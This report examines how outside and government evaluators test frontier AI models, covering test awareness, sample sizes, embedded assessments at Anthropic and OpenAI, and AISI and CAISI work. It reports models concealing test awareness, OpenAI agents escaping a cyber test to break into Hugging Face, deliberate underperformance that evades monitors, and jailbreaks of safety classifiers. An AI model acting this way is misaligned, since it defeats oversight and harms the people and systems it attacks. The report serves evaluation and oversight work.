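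A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of testing 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning. A second method, which turns internal states into readable text, showed signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Anthropic produced all of these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check them without white-box access.

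Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, which seems too strong. Covert actions appeared in all four conditions of the o3 experiment, so a black-box test would have caught the problem but understated its frequency, by a little under half in the worse case. The danger is greater with a model that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody is testing it, and black-box results cannot rule out such a model.

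Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning and internal activations, to versions with fewer safeguards, and to the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). If a developer can reduce a model's awareness of being tested by intervening in its internals, Apollo wants outsiders to have an endpoint that does the same. In general, it wants outsiders to get the equivalent of any access the developer's own evaluation relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

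Much of this could still happen remotely. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for going beyond black-box methods, and they discuss technical safeguards that would protect both the evaluator and the developer's model data. An evaluator with full access to a model's internals still could not tell whether the company's monitors work or whether anyone reads the alerts, so Charnock and colleagues propose employee-like access.

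### How a cap on runs limits a claim

Models do not behave the same way every time, so the number of runs matters even if the access is otherwise perfect. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, a rate taken from real tests. Each run then has a 91.8% chance of looking clean. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them look clean is 0.918 multiplied by itself once for each run:

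- 10 runs: 0.918^10, or about 42%
- 50 runs: 0.918^50, or about 1.4%

A tester with only ten runs could quite easily report, in good faith, that the behaviour never occurred.

By the same reasoning, a clean result can support only a limited claim. If a tester sees no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Fifty clean runs therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 6%, and a claim that it is below 1% requires about 300.

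In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran three scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, leaking information or letting someone die. It saw no misaligned action in ten runs of each. For any one scenario, 3/n gives an upper bound of 30% on the rate of misaligned action, and the exact formula gives 26%. Pooling all thirty runs lowers the bound to about 10%, but that applies to the average across the three scenarios, and the rate in one of them could be higher. METR called its sample very limited and drew no confident conclusions from it.

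Rare behaviour is much harder to rule out. The workarounds that Anthropic caught in Mythos 5.1 appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure was that rare. At the roughly $10 that AISI paid for a long cyber run, this would cost $300,000, which a developer could easily afford but a small nonprofit might not be able to.

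All these figures treat the runs as independent, but real runs often are not. They may share a prompt, a harness and a simulated company, so a detail that reveals the test in one run can reveal it in all of them. If a tester runs each of five scenarios ten times, and repeats of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the fifty runs carry roughly as much information as nine independent runs. The upper bound after a clean result is then closer to 30% than to 6%. A tester with a limited budget would often do better to write more scenarios than to repeat the ones it has.

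### Why the final checkpoint may be too late

Some harm could occur before a model reaches the public, because developers use new models internally first. METR tried to allow for this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by assuming that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in internal use 60 days earlier, and projecting the trend forward. Its worst-case estimate was that by April 2026 OpenAI's models could complete tasks of about 13 hours half the time. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol was close to that projection under METR's standard scoring, but far above it when cheats were counted as successes. The projection was also conditional on no major breakthrough, which an outsider is poorly placed to foresee.

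Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) bases a different argument on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo reasons that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for investigators to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Either condition might develop during training, so an intermediate checkpoint might reveal a tendency that the finished model has learned to hide.

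If a developer's staff notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on nicer-looking examples, each correction may be sensible. But if they do this often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to keep its reasoning presentable. A tester who sees only the final checkpoint cannot know how many times the developer made such corrections.

Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and reward signals, or review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. For checkpoint testing, the developer could run a fixed set of outsiders' tests itself and return the transcripts, which Apollo thinks companies should try right away. This would protect the developer's secrets but put it back in charge of running the tests. Apollo prefers direct access to the checkpoints, because an evaluator can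 then follow up on what it finds.

Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea. It says that it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in practice that could be used to develop the methods. Its practical argument is stronger. Testing the final checkpoint delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to keep the tests short. Outsiders could instead examine earlier checkpoints while training continues.

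## Evaluators with employee-like access inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company. They can examine a model while training continues, as Apollo wants, and test the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to have access comparable to that of employees who do similar work, usually in the company's offices, where the company can protect sensitive material more easily.

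In exchange for this access, evaluators give up some control. They use a company laptop in a company office, sometimes with an escort, instead of their own sandbox and harness, and may have to leave their notes behind. In Adan and colleagues' terms, they see far more but have even less infrastructure authority, since the developer owns the whole environment and could stop the work by disabling an account. Lawyers in patent cases accept a similar trade-off when they inspect the other side's source code. They read it on the other side's secured computers, take no copies away and leave a record of every visit.

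The developer also takes risks. An evaluator on site may overhear a conversation or see a system outside the agreed scope, and employees may mention concerns they have not raised with their managers. The findings can also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's forensic report. Charnock and colleagues point out that while embedded assessment remains voluntary, companies can avoid these risks by refusing to invite evaluators.

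### The first exercises

In March 2026 METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. The exercise has happened only once, with a tentative plan for a follow-up, and METR's public account describes no procedure for cases where Anthropic declines to fix a weakness. Because the tester attacked a live system, the findings did not depend on Anthropic's description of it. But they revealed little about the parts METR did not test, and such findings become outdated quickly because developers keep changing their monitors.

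In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six because OpenAI invited them back twice. On the second visit, they cleared up questions about how OpenAI had built its datasets. On the third, they received a fuller set of transcripts after pointing out gaps in the earlier set.

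The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from records that OpenAI supplied, mainly about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. They estimated that the transcripts omitted around 10% of the agents' activity. The records were far too long to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable.

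OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These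 considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings. METR took no payment for the work, so this pressure came from its need for future access.

Charnock and colleagues count this as the second embedded assessment, but it overlapped with another at OpenAI that METR and Redwood did not describe until October. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

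OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. This rule was stricter than the one for the Hugging Face report, even though they did both pieces of work at OpenAI in the same summer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

In September both companies' chief executives promised to go further. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

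Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

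Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. The exclusion of architecture could matter because a new architecture might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example by giving the model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure this effect. METR can still test for it by observing the model, but may struggle to explain what it finds or anticipate the next change.

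METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio's current review is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward. Anthropic is also working with Faculty (Accenture's AI business) and talking to Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has its own task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

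METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitors again.

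| | Anthropic, lowest tier | Anthropic, middle tier | Anthropic, highest tier | OpenAI, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Narrow investigations | More information | Similar to internal risk assessment teams | Depends on the assessor's agreed scope |
| Publication | Needs Anthropic's approval | No approval needed | No approval needed | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic approves the text | Evaluator can dispute them publicly | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

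Altman promised broader access than the November agreements gave, at least to staff and their conversations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but says that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

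Neither programme has produced much yet. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications contained no report labelled as the work of its team inside Anthropic. It did include reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but METR reviewed such reports before it had a team there. OpenAI's assessors had only just started. It is too early to know how often either company will ask for redactions, or whether METR will use its right to object.

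### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI starts from statements that its evidence could contradict. A team of six will spend four months testing these claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

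Checking the first claim depends on training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. An outsider with access to an endpoint could begin to check the second, but checking the third depends on logs of internal use. In the first stage, OpenAI is providing such material for selected models and checkpoints. It is also providing its monitoring systems, researchers who can answer questions, and computing power for independent tests.

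The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, because a clean record of tests and internal use is much less reassuring if a model can hide its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to do so, can deliberately underperform in ways that evade monitors designed to catch it. The finding doesn't show that Astra would do this unprompted, but it does mean that Apollo can't take the fourth claim for granted.

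All four claims are also easier to refute than to establish. One clear case of attempted subversion in the logs would disprove the third, but finding none would support it only as far as the logs and the search are complete. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

Apollo's agreement has a special rule for information from discussions with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having a casual remark published as fact, but employees can still tell Apollo where to look.

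### Seven choices to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that developers and evaluators need to answer before an assessment begins. They published their recommendations in September, before either company announced its current terms.

They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their lifecycle. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the relevant activity and detect harm, and whether alerts reach someone in time. A high coverage figure is not enough. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

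For alignment, evaluators would test checkpoints from the training run as well as the finished model. During one part of OpenAI's training of o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Under the paper's proposal, evaluators would also ask alignment researchers whether their current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

Evaluators should combine direct access to systems, conversations with staff and internal documents, so they can check each against the others. Each source has weaknesses. Staff, for example, know things nobody has written down, but may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to another channel. The paper recommends that developers grant requests for relevant information by default and give a reason when they refuse. By contrast, OpenAI has a list of pre-approved employees, and an assessor has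 to ask to speak to anyone else.

A fixed stay is easy to plan but may end before the evaluators have finished. The Hugging Face investigation would have stopped after two days if OpenAI had not agreed to more. Evaluators could instead stay until they have met agreed criteria, but the two sides may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because a developer's systems change quickly and evaluators who remain can check whether repairs work. They acknowledge that evaluators who stay long may grow too close to the developer, and suggest that colleagues outside the company review the findings. Amodei's promise of ongoing access fits this recommendation better than Apollo's four months do.

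**When to visit.** If evaluators can't be present continuously, the paper recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. If the developer chooses the timing, it may invite evaluators when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would give a better picture of ordinary conditions, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting, managed devices and an escort.

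The contract with evaluators should set out their access rights, the security rules they must follow, and protections for their independence and from legal action. It could include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. It could also require evaluators to wait before taking a job with the developer or one of its competitors, as certain senior US bank examiners must for a year. The paper argues that banning anyone with past ties to a developer would go too far, because so few people have the necessary expertise.

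Publication can range from nothing at all to a detailed account of methods and evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, with evaluators keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but if the company used the clause, the public would learn little more than that a review had taken place. Anthropic's highest tier comes close to the paper's position on editorial control and redactions.

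A named senior employee should be accountable for the company's response to evaluators' serious concerns, and evaluators should be able to take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would also like a route to government, but expect that to be difficult while assessments are voluntary. Without one, an evaluator whose concerns the board rejects has no agreed way to raise them outside the company, and can only publish within the redaction rules or use whatever whistleblowing rights the law provides.

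### Objections and replies

Access to a company's records does not guarantee that evaluators will learn much from them, a point made in the title of a 2026 article from the US think tank Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators had the agents' raw reasoning but could not run the model to test which thoughts had caused which actions. The tests of the monitoring systems provided firmer evidence because they showed directly whether an attack got past a live monitor. Access is much more valuable when evaluators can use it to run experiments than when the developer only hands over files.

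Experts have also told Reuters that independence is a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers. OpenAI's programme gives the company a say in both the assessor and the scope. Goodfire is the hardest to call independent, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing and managing such conflicts, and avoiding significant commercial ties. That would help readers judge a report, but the developer would still decide whom to invite back.

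Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that employee-level access gives evaluators as much to read as an employee, and that a small team will spend most of its capacity keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

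Both can be right, depending on what the team claims to have done. One person found real weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks, so six should be able to find more. They would find it much harder to show that nothing serious remained. The US nuclear regulator stations as few as two resident inspectors at a power plant, but a plant's systems change much more slowly than an AI company's. Narrowing the scope, as Apollo has done, makes a small team more credible on the questions it takes on but leaves other questions unexamined.

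The companies' fear of leaks became an obstacle in the negotiations over publication, because an evaluator may need information that a company considers crucial intellectual property to assess a risk. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR got good publication terms from Anthropic, but it is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a lesser-known group may have less bargaining power.

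### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak described himself as OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for raising safety concerns. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took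 this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI disputes these accounts. It says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that. An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right.

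On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluators. Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

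The chilling effect could exist even if OpenAI's account is correct, because an employee may not know where helping an evaluator ends and mishandling information begins. A list of approved contacts makes that line clearer for the people on it, but is less helpful to anyone else with a concern to raise. Under the terms Apollo has described, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unlisted employee who approaches them.

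## Government institutes that run their own test facilities

A government institute that builds its own test facility needs only the model from the developer. It can avoid most of the rules about notes and contacts that developers set for embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's computers. The UK's AISI runs its cyber tests this way, with its own staff, software and simulated networks.

### How the UK institute tests a model

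AISI began building its testing team in November 2023. In 2024 it argued that a state body can draw on national security information as well as check a company's claims, which any outsider with no stake in the result can do. Testing whether a model would help an attacker requires knowing how real attackers work, and much of that is secret. AISI therefore starts from a "risk model", a specific route from a capability to serious harm, and designs tasks to cover it. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for example, the prompts should resemble an inexperienced person's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between such people and a model.

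AISI's most demanding cyber tasks are "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. It built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Shorter flag-finding tasks test one skill at a time, and strong models now do well on them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

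The ranges are easier than many real targets. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. A model that finishes one can evidently sustain a long attack, but it may not be able to get past a company's defences.

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, open-source software that it wrote. Inspect supplies the prompts and tools and can grade the answers. For open-ended questions, AISI has another model grade the answers using a rubric written by experts, and calibrates that model against experts' own scores. AISI tunes prompts and tools on different tasks from the ones it scores, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

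AISI has its own security team, whose monitoring uncovered the misconduct by agents in its July 2026 cyber tests. Developers also let AISI, as a "trusted testing partner", switch off their cyber filters, so it can test unfiltered models from competing companies on the same cyber range. In July it was using seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. A developer could hardly do the same, since its rivals are unlikely to lend it their unfiltered models.

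AISI still needs the developer to supply the model and to cooperate with some of its methods. For example, AISI uses fine-tuning to try to bring out a model's full ability, but it can't fine-tune a closed model unless the developer lets it. Tests of safeguards depend on the developer even more. AISI did not complete its check of GPT-5.5's patched filters, which DigitalToday attributes to a configuration issue in the deployment environment. AISI could not use its own ranges for this check because the filters run on OpenAI's systems.

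### The US centre

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST and formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. It too works with developers by voluntary agreement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what one developer provided. Anthropic had an agreement with each institute, and the work grew from consultations into continuing access at several stages of development.

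Much of the testing concerned Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", the filters that look for jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy version and adapt it to harder ones. It also gave testers details of how the safeguards worked, the weaknesses it knew about and the list of requests it prohibited.

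The testers could see the classifiers' scores. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the filter blocked a request, but someone who can see the score knows whether a change in wording has helped, and can keep improving an attack that still fails. Results obtained this way probably overstate how quickly a criminal would succeed, though seeing the scores helps testers find weaknesses before launch.

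The institutes found several weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. Early classifiers let harmful material through if a note falsely claimed that a human had reviewed it. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to hide them from the filter. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

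This arrangement gave the institutes much less control than AISI has over a range. They brought their own expertise and attack methods, but Anthropic supplied the target, the documents and the scores. Anthropic also wrote the account, which generally credits the findings to the two institutes jointly, so readers can't judge how much CAISI did or could do alone.

The network of government institutes has published some evidence of the US role in its joint exercises. The US institute was one of three leaders of the first exercise, in November 2024, and tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in 14 languages. For the second, Adan and colleagues found only a record of US comments on the cyber analysis. They coded this evidence as low quality, so the US may have done more. The US took no part in the third exercise.

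US testing rules have also been hard to examine. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and right had written to request its release. AISI's agreements with developers are not fully public either, but the institute has described its ranges, its network settings and the filters it switches off in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

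### Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, AISI missed the pre-release tests of one of the most capable models then available. Access to Anthropic's models had already become a diplomatic problem. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

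Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The following week the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before its release, although comparable US organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had not previously done this with its own models.

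The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and one British government source said emphatically that AISI had not tested the model. The Cabinet Office did not dispute this in its statement to ITPro. It said AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before.

Anthropic gave no reason and declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's article. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but the newspaper had no confirmation. A week earlier, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. That statement is consistent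 with the officials' suspicion, but also with Anthropic simply expanding access in stages.

Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to selected US organisations, but this may not explain the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Mythos 5 had the same restriction and AISI was still able to test it. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations in August, after its models attacked real systems during tests. The pause could have contributed, but it would not explain why US testers got the model and British ones did not.

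AISI could have used Fable 5.1, which went on general release that day, but it would have learned mainly about Fable's stricter filters. Attackers could also have already exploited any weakness it found after launch. As Ticong notes, AISI lost the period when a developer can still change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

Earlier results could only partly substitute for a test of Mythos 5.1. In AISI's first published tests, Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in six of ten, and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had solved that range before. If two checkpoints of one model can differ this much, a test of Mythos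 5 can't establish what Mythos 5.1 can do. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 turned Firefox flaws into full exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

Other outsiders did test Fable 5.1, including METR and firms that Anthropic hired to attack the model's safeguards. One of these firms, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, although in four sessions it produced a working exploit with help from a less capable model. AISI might have done better, since both government institutes had found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's earlier filters, and hired testers don't have a government's access to secret intelligence.

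Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, called the decision "just the start of what is to come". He thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, which would mean the model went to the less capable tester. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

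In August the Financial Times reported that the UK Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the latest models. European officials were in an even weaker position. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 that September after months of talks, but Anthropic had already replaced the model by then.

TNW suggested judging the decision by the next launch, since the missed test would look like an exception if AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI did get that model early, in November. Help Net Security and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* both list AISI among the outsiders who tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before launch.

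That makes a permanent exclusion much less likely, but it gave AISI no more control. The institute had the same ranges, staff and computers in September as in July, and it could not use them to test Mythos 5.1 without access to the model. In Adan and colleagues' terms, AISI has design authority and most of the infrastructure authority, but the developer keeps the part that covers model access. The developer can withdraw access for one launch and restore it for the next without explaining either decision.

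### Three joint tests between governments

AISI is in a strong position compared with most other government institutes. Adan and colleagues examined the three joint exercises published by the international network, which took place between November 2024 and July 2025. They used the published reports to record what each of the ten member institutes did in each exercise, which gave them 29 records because the US missed the last one.

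Each institute's role in design was coded as leading part of the exercise, contributing something new such as tasks or measures, or only translating, annotating and analysing. Its role in running models was coded as running the main tests, running its own variations or having no recorded role. The coding also records whether the institute used the models directly or worked with another institute's results. The table gives each institute's totals out of the exercises in which it had a recorded role.

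| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | None | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | None | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
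| Canada | None | None | None |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, for example, Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot. It also wrote the guide for human annotators and the scoring software. The members discussed the harm categories together, but Singapore decided how to measure them.

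Wealth does not fully explain which countries ran models. Canada is rich, but its recorded work consisted of translation, annotation and analysis, much like Kenya's. In the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents, the EU AI Office by contrast ran cyber evaluations that other institutes had designed.

Kenya's part in the design grew between the two exercises. In February its institute annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July it built ten new tasks, with tools, about fraud, phishing and impersonation. France's was the only other institute outside the leaders to contribute new tasks. Kenyan staff also translated and annotated data, helped analyse the cyber results, and are listed as co-authors of both reports.

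Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed substantially to the design, and all three ran models, but there is no record of Kenya doing so. Adan and colleagues also found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse what it had helped build. If Kenyan officials wanted to know whether a newer model was better at phishing in Kiswahili, they might have to ask another institute to test it.

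This may have affected the quality of the results. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and generally most often for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, though they don't claim this caused the errors.

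Control over a test evidently didn't guarantee an institute reliable scoring in its own language. Although Japan co-led the February exercise and ran its own tests, the scorer's results differed from people's judgments most often on Japanese (18.9%).

The leaders also used models that developers could not withhold from them, an advantage AISI lacks when it tests an unreleased commercial model. The pilot used Llama 3.1, and Singapore's multilingual tests used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, all of which have downloadable weights.

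### Twelve African projects

The joint tests followed up on the main part of the study, which looked at African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Adan and colleagues found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers independently coded every project, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

The possible ratings for independence are none, minimal, partial and high. A team with partial independence controls test design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A team with high independence also controls how it runs the tests and is limited only by its resources.

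The two projects that reached the high rating were Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages. South African universities built SAfriSenti using their own computers and paid cloud services. They had no outside funding for the project and depended on volunteers to label the tweets. Lelapa AI, also in South Africa, was partly independent. It held only part of its infrastructure because it relied on free Microsoft credits.

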